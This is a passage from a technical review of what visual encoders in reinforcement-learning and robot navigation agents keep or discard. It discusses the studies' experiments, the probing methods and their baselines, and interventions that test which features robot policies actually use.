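An encoder can also discard too much. Inverse dynamics did well in the walking and running tasks, but it doesn't train an encoder to record things that the agent doesn't control. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, demonstrated this problem in a game where a paddle has to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained a policy on each code. Two images of the paddle are enough to tell which way it moved, so an encoder trained on inverse dynamics doesn't need to record the fruit. A decoder recovered the fruit's position from the inverse-dynamics code only with a large error, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Adding coloured circles to the background made the agent perform even worse.

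*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) presents the same tendency as an advantage. In one of its experiments, the actions move one dot while a second dot moves by itself. The encoder was trained on inverse dynamics and on predicting its own next code, and its codes varied substantially in only two directions, the number needed to locate the controlled dot. This is desirable if the second dot is a distractor, but not if it represents something the agent must respond to, such as a traffic light.

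Adding a prediction of the current reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rakelly and colleagues prove this with two states that give the same reward now but need different actions to reach a larger reward next. A code that merges the two states is still enough to predict the current reward and to infer each action from consecutive codes, but an agent that uses it earns only half the possible return.

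The VIBES objective rules out this merger because it trains the code to predict both the reward and the next code. The same action leads from the two states to places with different rewards, so the reward term gives those places different codes. The merged code can't predict which of them will come next.

Reacher tests this because the goal is in a new place in each episode and no action can move it. On the version with distractors, VIBES scored 930, the best earlier method scored 598, and DreamerV3 scored 332. Freed and colleagues think that many methods neglect the goal because they concentrate on what the agent's actions influence. This hypothesis doesn't fit DreamerV3 very well, since DreamerV3 learns from rewards and whole images. A small goal may contribute too little to its image loss compared with a large moving background.

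Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues provide better evidence that an encoder can lose the Reacher goal because its training doesn't require it. StarWM's attention module learns partly from inverse dynamics, which doesn't depend on the goal. It also learns from a contrastive signal, which favours features that change little within an episode but differ between episodes. Both the goal and a continuous background video fit that description. The agent scored 690 with unrelated frames behind the arm, but 391 with a continuous video. Training the attention module on reward prediction as well raised the score with continuous video to 789.

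Instead of scores, a related test without rewards measured how well a probe could recover an object's position from the encoder's code. The object stayed still during each episode. The probe explained 80 per cent of the variation in position when the background frames were unrelated and 13 per cent when they formed a continuous video. The object was equally visible in both cases, so the background determined how much information about its position the encoder kept.

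### What one task ignores, another may need

Training with a reward can keep the goal in the code, but it also makes the code specific to that reward. The vehicle that later has to stop at grey obstacles has the same problem. Freed and colleagues list this as a limitation of VIBES and say that the agent has to relearn the code when the reward changes. They contrast VIBES with DreamerV4, which trains on unlabelled video without a specific task but needs a much larger model and dataset.

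*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) first trains its encoder from actions alone, without a reward, so the encoder is likely to leave out a goal that the agent can't move. Training on the task may then change the encoder, so its output can come to include the goal.

Rakelly and colleagues study training that makes an encoder's current code and the action as informative as possible about the next code. They prove that the resulting code is enough for any reward that depends only on the state. The code can leave out noise that is redrawn at every step, but it must keep everything predictable, including a video playing behind the robot. They conjecture that no code with less information would be enough for every task. If they are right, an encoder that discards all predictable scenery can't support every possible future reward.

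The maze experiments in *DMC-VB* suggest that a broader code can help. Ortiz and colleagues hid the green sphere and trained an encoder on a million steps of walks between random places. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on only ten walks from one fixed place to another. This policy did better than one whose encoder had learned from the ten walks alone. Those walks cover a single route, so they provide little training signal for distinguishing places elsewhere in the maze.

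*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) tries to put off the choice of what to discard by giving its model a query that specifies which object matters and determines what the code keeps. In one test, images decoded from the code showed the block named in the query and the green block that marked the goal. Linear probes could still recover the physical quantities needed for the task when the scene contained several moving distractors, some of which looked like the target.

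## Navigation encoders built to leave appearance out

If training made an encoder keep only the information its task needs, agents trained for different tasks should have different codes. Straub, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *Insights on Visual Representations for Embodied Navigation Tasks*, tested this in simulated agents and found that slight changes to the task had no measurable effect on the code. Other researchers have tried to force the encoder to be selective by changing what the code must be useful for, making the code narrower, or withholding colour from the start.

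### Agents that look for different objects

In the experiments described in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (Wijmans, Straub and colleagues, 2020), an agent moves through a digital copy of a real indoor space and has to find a named object, such as the fridge, and stop with a good view of it. The encoder turns each colour image into a code of 256 numbers. The target's name is added to the code only afterwards, so an image gets the same code whatever the agent is looking for.

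Wijmans and colleagues randomly split the target objects into two halves, A and B, and trained separate agents on each half for about 61 million steps, with the same rooms and available actions. An agent trained on A may have to walk round a B object but never has to find one, so a minimal code for A could presumably drop much of what distinguishes the B objects from one another.

Comparing two networks' codes number by number would be misleading, because networks can hold the same information in different arrangements. One network might record the distance to a wall in its first number, and another might spread it over the third and the seventh. The study therefore uses projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). The researchers give both networks the same images and look for a direction in each code such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible.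 They then look for the next pair of directions, and so on. If ρᵢ is the correlation for pair i, and αᵢ measures how much of the code's activity lies along it, the distance between the two codes is

D = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

Suppose two pairs of directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, and the first pair has 80 per cent of the weight. The weighted average is 0.82, so the distance is 0.18.

That figure means little by itself, since networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights also differ. Wijmans and colleagues therefore compared the distance between A networks and B networks with the distance between networks trained on the same half, and found them about equal. The result held in four other environments and for a second type of encoder, so the choice of targets seemed to affect the code no more than the random starting weights did.

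They also froze an encoder trained on A and trained a new policy on top of it to find the B objects. This policy learned faster than an agent trained on B from scratch. The encoder had evidently kept what an agent needs to find the B objects, even though finding them earned no reward during the encoder's training.

This is evidence against the idea that training on a task produces a code with only what that task needs. But the two tasks require much of the same information. An agent on its way to the fridge may use the sofa as a landmark, so even minimal codes for A and B could be very similar. Wijmans and colleagues' main caveat is that the tasks are similar. The codes did diverge in one case in the 2019 study, when the tasks kept the agents in separate parts of the environment. What an agent sees during training may therefore affect its code more than which objects it has to find.

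PWCCA can also miss faint features, as a three-colour affordance map can. If the two codes in the example also had an uncorrelated direction with 1 per cent of the total weight, the distance would rise only from 0.18 to about 0.19. The frozen-encoder test doesn't have this weakness, because a policy can amplify a faint feature.

Wijmans and colleagues put about 80 per cent of the network's 1.7 million parameters in the encoder, because an agent with a larger policy could do the task even when the encoder's weights were random and frozen. This suggests why unneeded information survives. A random encoder passes on a great deal of information about the image, so training has to remove the irrelevant features, and a reward for reaching the fridge provides little incentive to remove them.

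*Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (Son, Kim and Seo, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that learn by imitating recorded actions. Errors in the predicted action train the encoder only indirectly, so its codes are often ambiguous about which action to take. Visual distractors increase this ambiguity.

### A blind agent that steers by another agent's memory

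In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) train the encoder's representation by having a second agent, which can't see, navigate with it. Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* compares the method to letting someone look round an apartment, then blindfolding them and sending them to a particular table. If they get there without bumping into anything, their memory of the apartment was useful.

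The code in this design is a memory that the main agent updates at every step from the new image, the old memory and its last action. Training works as follows:

1. The main agent walks a long route through a simulated building. At regular waypoints, the training procedure copies its memory.
2. It gives each copy to a batch of blind agents, the "moles". Each mole has to reach a different nearby subgoal.
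3. A mole receives the copied memory, the position of its subgoal and its own last action, but no images. The copy stays the same for the whole of its short walk.
4. The simulator computes the shortest path to each subgoal. The loss measures how far the mole's actions depart from that path, and the error trains both the mole and the network that built the memory.

After this training, Bono and colleagues discard the moles and train the main agent on its actual task.

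If nothing stands between the waypoint and the subgoal, a mole can succeed by walking straight towards the subgoal, whatever the memory contains. Bono and colleagues therefore drop subgoals for which the ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance is too low. A subgoal 3 metres away in a straight line would be a poor test if the walk were 3.1 metres, but if a wall made the walk 7 metres, the mole would need information about where the wall ends.

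The moles' blindness also affects what the memory has to contain. Bono and colleagues describe an agent that has walked round a square obstacle and seen the door through which it entered. If the agent can still see, it has little need to remember the obstacle, because it can avoid it when it next comes into view. Information that helps with only one step can leave the memory at the next update. A mole cannot look again, so the memory has to contain the obstacle in advance. Because several moles leave from each waypoint, the memory also has to cover more directions than the main agent's own route.

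As with Scholz and colleagues' vehicle, the loss neither directly rewards nor penalises recording a wall's colour. The moles push the memory to hold enough information for local navigation, and only its limited capacity pushes it to drop the rest. Colour might even help indirectly, if a red door lets the main agent recognise a place it has already passed and correct its estimate of where the walls are.

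Bono and colleagues also trained probes on the memory and concluded that it favours navigability over reconstruction. The two can differ. Suppose one decoded floor plan gets the outline of every table slightly wrong but includes all the doorways, while another gets every outline right but shows one narrow doorway as closed. The second may match the true plan at more points, but it shows a room as unreachable, so a memory that supports the first plan is better for navigation.

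Both plans describe the shape of the building, though, and neither includes the colours or textures of its walls. The probe result therefore supports the claim that the memory emphasises the parts of the layout that matter for moving, but it doesn't show that the memory has lost those colours or textures.

The agents also performed significantly better on a real robot in an office building, where the camera images differ from those in the simulator. This is evidence that they are robust to changes in appearance, but lighting, texture, geometry and the robot's motion all changed together. The main agent's final training uses a different objective, which could put appearance back into the memory if appearance helped with the new task.

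### Ten numbers between the camera and the policy

Narrowing the code is a more direct way to make an encoder select what it keeps. *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (Eftekhar, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) starts from EmbCLIP, an agent that searches simulated houses for a given type of object. EmbCLIP uses a frozen copy of CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder trained on captioned pictures. It combines CLIP's output with the target and the previous action into a code of 1,568 numbers. Much of the information in this code may be useless for the search, such as the texture of a couch when the agent is looking for keys.

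Eftekhar and colleagues insert a small module, the codebook, between this code and the policy. The codebook consists of 256 entries **c**₁ to **c**₂₅₆, each a list of 10 numbers that the agent learns during training. For each image, a one-layer network assigns the entries weights p₁ to p₂₅₆, which are positive and add up to 1. The new code is the weighted average

**h** = Σᵢ pᵢ**c**ᵢ,

which has 10 numbers. A further layer expands it again before it reaches the policy, but this can't restore anything that the 10 numbers have lost. Only the reward for the task trains the codebook. During training, the researchers randomly set a tenth of the weights to zero, since the agent would otherwise tend to rely on a handful of entries.

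The target enters before the bottleneck, unlike in Wijmans and colleagues' agents, so the same image can get one code when the agent is looking for a television and another when it is looking for keys. An encoder without access to the target has to keep whatever any of the targets might require. This codebook can drop information about the television during a search for keys, except what helps the agent avoid it or work out where the keys might be.

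Eftekhar and colleagues trained agents with and without the codebook in the ProcTHOR houses, then tested them in four sets of houses without further training. In the table, path efficiency is the shortest route's length divided by the agent's, averaged over all searches, with failures counted as zero.

| Test houses | Success, EmbCLIP | Success, with codebook | Path efficiency, EmbCLIP | Path efficiency, with codebook |
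|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 67.7% | 73.7% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| ArchitecTHOR | 55.8% | 58.3% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| RoboTHOR | 51.3% | 55.0% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| AI2-iTHOR | 70.0% | 78.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

The codebook agent found its target more often in all four, but by less direct routes. In ProcTHOR, path efficiency divided by success rate averages about 72 per cent per successful search for EmbCLIP and 66 per cent for the codebook agent. The codebook agent still took fewer steps per search, 136 on average against 182, because EmbCLIP made many unnecessary turns on the spot.

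The researchers then moved both agents to houses in Habitat, a different simulator. When they retrained only a small adaptation module, the codebook agent succeeded in 50.3 per cent of searches and EmbCLIP in 36.5 per cent. When they retrained everything, EmbCLIP succeeded in 58 per cent and the codebook agent in 55 per cent. EmbCLIP's larger code may have contained something useful that the codebook agent's narrower code had lost.

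These scores don't show which features the bottleneck removed, so Eftekhar and colleagues examined the codes. They report that the codebook's output gives better information than the original code about the distance to the goal, but that its ability to identify the individual objects in view "diminishes significantly". This is more direct evidence of selection than the moles provide, because it shows a loss as well as a gain. However, a feature that is harder to read may still be partly present. The codes could also lose objects' identities but keep their colours, since brown surfaces might help an agent search for keys if most tables are brown.

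The size of the bottleneck also can't show whether the encoder leaves appearance out. The code is a weighted average of the codebook's 256 entries, so it can lie anywhere between them and isn't limited to the 8 bits (log₂ 256) that picking a single entry would allow. If each of the code's 10 numbers independently took just four distinguishable values, it could carry 20 bits, and recording which of eight colours a sofa has takes only 3. The codebook makes irrelevant detail harder to keep, because that detail takes up space needed for the distance to the goal, but some can still remain.

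### One number for each patch of the image

The laboratory that developed the moles has since tried a bottleneck that preserves the layout of the image. It applies to vision transformers, encoders that divide an image into square patches and normally describe each patch with hundreds of numbers. The bottleneck reduces each patch to one number before the policy receives it. In experiments, a fast-moving robot travelled 24 kilometres through a real building over 966 runs. The laboratory reports that the bottleneck produced interpretable features linked to affordances.

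A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches would give 14 × 14 = 196 numbers, one per patch. That is far more than the codebook's 10, but the policy receives only one fact, or one mixture of facts, about each patch. If the robot mainly needs to find clear floor, it would make sense for each number to be high for clear floor and low for everything else.

The code is also easy to inspect, because one can draw its 196 numbers as a small grey picture and lay it over the camera image. Unlike a map made by principal component analysis, this picture shows the whole code. But if the picture is bright on the floor and dark on the furniture, the numbers might follow clear ground, or they might follow the colour of the carpet if the building has the same carpet throughout. A real number can also encode both clear ground and colour, with 0.9 for clear floor, 0.2 for a white wall and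 0.1 for a grey one. The picture would then look like a map of affordances, even though the policy could tell the walls apart.

Separating these explanations would require changing the carpet or painting the wall and checking whether the code changes. A link between features and affordances shows that the code contains something useful for moving, but neither that link nor successful driving in one building shows that the code leaves out appearance.

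### Depth images

A depth image gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel instead of its colour. Repainting a wall doesn't move it, so an ideal depth image stays the same, and so does any code computed from it. This holds for colours that never occurred in training and for an encoder with random weights. Among the designs here, only this one ensures by construction that paint doesn't affect the code, so we can know this without a probe or driving test.

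A code computed from depth images can be invariant to colour and still be far from minimal. Depth images contain the shape of a lamp, the folds of a curtain and the moulding on a ceiling, and these details may not matter to a robot on the floor.

A probe might even read colour out of a code that colour does not affect. Suppose that all the round obstacles in a building are black and all the square ones are grey. A probe could then name the colour every time from a code that records shape, although repainting an obstacle would leave the code unchanged. Such a code carries information about colour under the mutual-information definition of invariance, because colour and shape are correlated in the data. Repainting an obstacle tests whether colour itself affects the code, which a probe cannot show because it detects only correlation.

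The guarantee also depends on where the depth comes from. *Enhancing Vision-Based Policies with Omni-View and Cross-Modality Knowledge Distillation* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes its depth images as appearance-invariant, but a neural network estimates them from colour camera images. If new paint or a change of light alters the estimated distances, appearance gets back into the code. The estimating network may be very resistant to such changes, but that would need to be measured.

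Li and Zhao use depth to train an agent that has only one ordinary camera. They first train a "teacher" on depth images that cover the full circle around the robot. They then train a "student" to copy the actions of an expert from colour images and, at the same time, to produce codes that resemble the teacher's. If **z**ᵢ is the teacher's code for a situation and **y**ᵢ the student's, the second part of the loss averages

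−ln [ exp(s(**z**ᵢ, **y**ᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(**z**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ) / τ) ]

over the situations in a batch. Here s is the cosine of the angle between two codes, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss is low if the student's code is close to the teacher's code for nearly the same position and far from its codes for other positions.

Matching the teacher's code does little to encourage the student to encode colour, but the loss barely penalises it for doing so. Suppose the student adds a colour signal at right angles to all the teacher's codes, a tenth as long as the rest of its own code. Every cosine similarity is then multiplied by 1/√1.01, a decrease of about 0.5%, so their order stays the same and the loss changes only slightly. Li and Zhao also reduce the weight of this part of the loss from 0.9 to 0.1 during training, so the part for copying actions dominates by the end.

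They report a success rate about 15 per cent higher than other single-camera methods, and about 19 per cent more distance without a collision. They also compare codes across scenes and take high similarity as a sign that a policy will transfer. This comparison addresses the question more directly than a driving score does, but similarity between scenes means little unless it is compared with similarity between different positions, much as in Luo and colleagues' denoising factor.

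### A yellow patch on the floor

Depth images omit colour whether or not the task needs it. Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *GaussGym*, a simulator that turns phone scans, existing datasets and generated videos into realistic scenes for training legged robots. In one experiment, a robot had to reach a goal behind some clutter, and during training it received a negative reward for entering a yellow patch on the floor. The policy that used a colour camera avoided the patch, but the policy that used only depth did not.

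The patch is flat, so it looks like ordinary floor in a depth image. If the patch is equally likely to lie on the left or the right of an obstacle, and the shape of the scene doesn't indicate which, a depth-only policy will meet it half the time whichever side it chooses. Training cannot improve on that, because the encoder receives no information about where the patch is.

The yellow patch, like the green marks in Scholz and colleagues' arena, doesn't affect movement, so an encoder trained only to predict movement can do so without keeping it. But the patch does affect the reward and the best route, which the marks don't. A bisimulation would put yellow floor and bare floor in different groups, while a depth encoder merges them.

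The encoder in GaussGym's colour-camera agent is trained in two ways. One part of the network uses the encoder's code to predict the shape of the scene, including the height of the ground, and another uses it to choose movements. A flat patch of colour doesn't help predict shape, so any pressure to record the patch has to come from the part that chooses movements, through the penalty. In DBC's highway task, by contrast, colour didn't enter the reward.

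The colour policy's success is evidence that its code contained enough information about the patch to steer round it, but doesn't show that the code had dropped the other colours in the scene. One could check by moving the patch, then repainting the clutter while leaving the patch yellow. If the encoder kept only what affects behaviour, its code would change when the patch moved but hardly change when the clutter was repainted. Painting the patch blue would be harder to interpret, since the agent has learned only that yellow floor brings a penalty. The agent should cross the blue floor if it is harmless and go round it if the hazard is still there, but nothing in its training would have taught it to avoid blue floor.

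## What probes find in a code and what the agent uses

A probe could check whether the code of GaussGym's colour-camera robot also contains the colours of the clutter, but a probe can find a feature that an agent ignores and miss one that it depends on.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen encoder on many images in which they know the property of interest, such as whether the nearest obstacle is black or grey, and stores each code with the right answer. The probe then learns to predict the answer from the code alone. A linear probe computes

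ŷ = **w** · **z** + b,

where **z** is the code, **w** contains one weight for each number in the code, and b is a constant. For a property with two values, such as black or grey, the answer depends on whether ŷ is above or below a threshold. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the code and the answer, so it can read properties that no weighted sum captures.

The score comes from images that the researcher kept out of the fitting. For categories it is usually the percentage of right answers, which means little without the score for always naming the commonest category. If 70 per cent of the obstacles are black, a probe that has learned nothing can still be right 70 per cent of the time. For quantities such as distance, the usual score is

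R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. If three obstacles are 1, 2 and 3 metres away and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then R² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The researcher should hold out whole episodes or whole parts of a building, because a probe can otherwise score well by memorising nearly identical frames.

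### A letter that means nothing

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks that process language drop a feature they can't use. In their synthetic task, a network receives two strings of the letters a and b, each up to 30 letters long, and has to determine whether both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c, which has no connection with the right answer, at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings.

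An encoder with 200 hidden units turned each string into a code, and a classifier compared the two codes. After training on 20,000 pairs, the network answered correctly for all 5,000 pairs in a separate set. Ravichander and colleagues then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict whether a string contained a c. The probe was right for 90.3 per cent of new strings, compared with 50.2 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Since the network's perfect score means that the c never changed its answers, the code contained a feature that the network's behaviour didn't depend on.

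They repeated the experiment with a c that had some connection to the other letters or to the answer:

| Strings that contain a c | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| A random half | 90.3% |
| The first string of a pair, if it begins with a | 93.6% |
| Either string, if it begins with a | 91.1% |
| Both strings of every matching pair | 100% |

In the last row, the c reveals the answer, so a network could learn to use it and ignore the first letters. The probe can't show whether the network did this. It scores higher than it does for the random c, but no score between 90 and 100 per cent marks the point at which a network starts to use a feature. Finding out would require deleting the c from some matching pairs and checking whether the network's answers change.

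Ravichander and colleagues trained versions of the encoder with between 10 and 600 hidden units. All did the task about equally well, but the probe was less accurate on the smaller ones, which fits the idea that a small code leaves less room for irrelevant detail. Probe size mattered less. Probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units all did considerably better than chance, and larger probes weren't consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

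The green marks in the vehicle's arena resemble the random c, since they don't affect the correct output and the loss doesn't penalise recording them, so the same reasoning applies to pictures as to text. The vehicle's code still may not contain the marks, because its network has to predict exact distances, and a trace of a mark can cause errors for training to correct. A network that already classifies every pair correctly has little error left to learn from. A probe for the marks would have been a more sensitive check than the coloured maps, but Scholz and colleagues don't report one.

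### What a probe's score has to be compared with

Some of the information a probe finds may have been in the code before training, so an untrained network is a useful baseline here too. Ravichander and colleagues don't report a probe's score on an untrained network in the synthetic task, so we can't tell from the figure of 90.3 per cent whether training added information about the c or removed it. Training would have removed some if the untrained network's score were 99 per cent, and added some if it were 60 per cent.

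They did separate inherited information from learned information in an experiment with English sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the codes of an encoder trained on that version with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. For the same kind of encoder trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9 per cent.

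Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even with random vectors, the probe's accuracy depended little on whether tense varied in the training pairs. The same complication applies to a navigation agent built on a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP, because a probe may find wall colours that were already in CLIP's code and remained after navigation training. The useful baseline is therefore the probe's accuracy on the code before navigation training.

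A large probe may also learn the answers by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. It gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Since the labels have no connection with anything the network learned, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task.

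For the vehicle, one could divide the arena into small squares, label each square "black" or "grey" by tossing a coin, and train the probe on these labels. Suppose a large probe scores 97 per cent on the real colour of the nearest disc and 91 per cent on the coin tosses. Its selectivity is only 6 points, so its high score on the real colour may reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than the content of the code. A linear probe that scored 95 and 58 per cent would have a selectivity of 37 points, which is much better evidence that the colour is easy to read from the code.

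High selectivity still doesn't show that the agent uses the colour. In the tense experiment, the probe succeeded even though tense was of no use for the task. It couldn't have done so by memorising words, because Ravichander and colleagues tested it on verbs that weren't used to fit it.

A researcher can instead try to remove the property from the code and see whether the behaviour changes. Ravichander and colleagues tried this by training an adversary, a second classifier, to detect the c while training the encoder to do the task and make the adversary fail. The encoder still kept the information. With the random c, the adversary's accuracy ended between 39 and 49 per cent, but a new probe trained afterwards detected the c with 94.5 to 100 per cent accuracy, which was higher than without any adversary. Even the adversary's lowest score showed that the information remained, because reversing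 its answers would have made it right 61 per cent of the time.

If the agent performs just as well after a property is actually removed from the code, it didn't need that property. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the removal may have damaged something else the agent needed.

### When a probe finds almost no geometry

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a probe finds very little but the robot still drives well. The robot has to reach a visible object named in an instruction, such as a chair. They first trained an expert that receives no images, only 159 numbers that give the goal's position, the robot's motion and the positions of obstacles. The expert's code is a hidden layer of 256 numbers, which the layers after it, called the action head, turn into speeds for the two wheels.

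They then froze the expert and trained a second encoder to produce a similar code from a colour image and the instruction. When the robot drives by camera, the expert's action head receives this learned code. The robot reached its goal in 90.4 per cent of episodes in the training room and 80.5 per cent in an unfamiliar one.

Subedi and colleagues fitted linear probes to both codes, using 53,556 states from 215 episodes and testing on episodes that they had kept separate:

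| Property | R², expert's code | R², learned code |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal | 1.000 | Near 0 |
| Distance to the goal | 1.000 | Near 0 |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.989 | Near 0 |

They also fed both codes into the same action head. The resulting actions agreed on steering direction in 84.3 per cent of the held-out states, and the left and right wheel speeds correlated at 0.56 and 0.60. They suggest that the learned code keeps the information needed for control but does not represent the geometry in the same way as the expert's code.

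The high scores for the expert's code are not surprising. The expert receives the goal's position as part of its input, and both hidden layers up to the code are wider than the input, so even random weights might have preserved most of the geometry. Probing an untrained expert would have provided a helpful baseline.

The learned code's low scores show only that weighted sums of its numbers predict the geometry poorly. Suppose a code is a single number z, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the distance to the nearest obstacle is |z|. The best linear prediction of the distance is a constant, so R² is 0. But a network with two hidden units, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), can add their outputs to get |z| exactly. The action head also has a hidden layer, so it could in principle use geometry that a linear probe can't detect. A nonlinear probe might have found it, but Subedi and colleagues used only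 linear ones.

The action head receives only the code, and the expert's steering depends on where the goal and the obstacles are. If the agent matches that steering more often than it would by chance, the code must contain some information about this geometry.

Subedi and colleagues give no chance level for the 84.3 per cent agreement, so it is unclear how far it exceeds chance. Independent choices would agree in 50 per cent of states if each code led to left turns half of the time, but in about 84 per cent (0.91² + 0.09²) if each led to left turns 91 per cent of the time. The wheel correlations suggest that the match isn't all chance, but they mix steering with speed. Wheel speeds can be correlated because both codes make the agent slow down in the same places, even if they make it turn in different directions. The correlation between the differences in left and right wheel speed would have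 been more informative.

The encoder was also trained to produce this agreement, since one part of the loss penalises differences between the two codes' actions. Without that part, the success rate in the training room was 51.0 per cent instead of 90.4. The agreement therefore shows that what the encoder learned directly in training carried over to new episodes. The robot's driving is better evidence that the learned code contains usable geometry, because a robot could hardly reach four out of five goals in an unfamiliar room without some information about where they are.

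These probes tested only for layout, as did the probes that Bono and colleagues fitted to the moles' memory. The expert never receives colours, but the learned code comes from colour images and from instructions that may ask for a black chair, so it must include some colour information. Neither the probes nor the steering comparison shows whether it also includes the colour of the walls.

### Robots that encode the instruction and pick up the wrong object

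Recent work on robot arms has found features that are easy to decode but have little influence. The arms run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested two of these models and two related ones that also learn to predict future images. They kept the scene the same and changed the object named in the instruction, for example from the ketchup to the milk, which was also within reach.

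In simulation, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Two of them also ran on real robots, where they went for the original object in 80.8 and 94.2 per cent of trials. Yet linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the internal codes of the two vision-language-action models.

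The probe result is less impressive than it appears, because the probes received the average of the codes for the instruction's words, one of which is the object's name. The probes were also almost perfect before the models were trained on the robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the models hadn't lost the information.

The instruction affected how well the robot performed, but the object name in it seldom determined which object the robot picked up. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered the success rate of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on the object tasks and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent on a set of tasks with different goals.

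A likely reason is that the training demonstrations often pair a scene with a single target, so a policy can fit them using the scene alone, even though the object's name is relevant to the best action. Jiang and colleagues also found that after training on the robot tasks, the main patterns in the instruction codes varied more with the scene and less with the named object. The probes remained almost perfectly accurate because a linear probe can read a feature that accounts for little of a code's variance.

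*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap in five vision-language-action models. Grant et al. varied the instruction, for instance by leaving it empty or negating it, and a linear probe on each model's late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. But the paper describes the models' behaviour as "largely invariant to the prompt". For example, π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to.

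That description overstates some of their own results. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on tasks where one scene allows several goals, and from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on tasks that differ in their objects. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes on the object tasks. The models seem to use the instruction mainly when the scene allows several goals, so a test in one kind of scene can't establish that a model never uses it.

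### Changing the code and watching the robot

Changing the code gives more direct evidence of what the agent uses than a probe does. Grant and colleagues recorded activations, the outputs of a network's internal units, while π0.5 carried out one task. They wrote these activations into the part of the network that generates movements while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The movements followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. With random activations of the same overall size, they did so in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, which is about chance.

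These activations therefore control the movement, and a test on a real arm suggests that they carry an object's position but not its identity. The researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations in place, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and picked up the wrong block if one was there.

Grant and colleagues also tried removing what a probe had found. They trained linear probes to predict the robot's movements from the activations, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98, and removed the directions that the probes used. For a single direction **w**, the changed code is

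**z**′ = **z** − ( (**w** · **z**) / (**w** · **w**) ) **w**.

If **z** is (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0), then **z**′ is (0, 4). A probe with the weights **w** now gives the same answer for every code, because the part of the code it reads is always zero. When Grant and colleagues ran the robot with these directions removed, it failed at its tasks, and they conclude that the network relies on the information in those directions.

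This is reasonable, but they report neither success rates nor what happens after removing random directions. The random comparison matters because a disturbance can make a robot fail even if it removes no specific information. In the injection experiment, random activations lowered success from 95 to 30 per cent on one set of tasks and from 92 to 0 per cent on another. Injecting them was a much larger disturbance than removing a few directions, so this result doesn't show that disturbance alone caused the failure after removal, but it does show why a removal test needs its own control.

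Finding that an edit to the code doesn't change behaviour can also mislead. Grant and colleagues took the 20 numbers, out of 1,024 in one layer of π0.5, that best distinguished four tasks, and replaced them with values from a different task. For three of the five task pairs, the robot still did its original task every time. The network might not use those 20 numbers to choose a task, or it might have the same information elsewhere. If a code contains two copies of an obstacle's colour, deleting one may not change the agent's behaviour even though the agent uses colour.

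In the maze game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Colour affects the best route, so a good code has to keep it. Researchers put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them. It went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials.

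They then added the same constant to every activation in one of the network's later layers. When they added 4.8, the agent went to the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, and when they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52 per cent. It could still find its way through the maze. Linear probes had identified the current target from the same layer with 97.6 per cent accuracy, so the target can be decoded from this layer, and the layer also influences which target the agent chooses.

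The shift doesn't show how the agent normally chooses, because it can push activations outside their usual range. In a stricter test, the researchers set activations to zero, a value that occurs in normal play, at the positions in the layer that correspond to three arms of the maze. Nothing blocked those arms, but the agent always went to the remaining one. When the researchers shuffled the keys and the gem, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. These activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting rather than the colour of a key.

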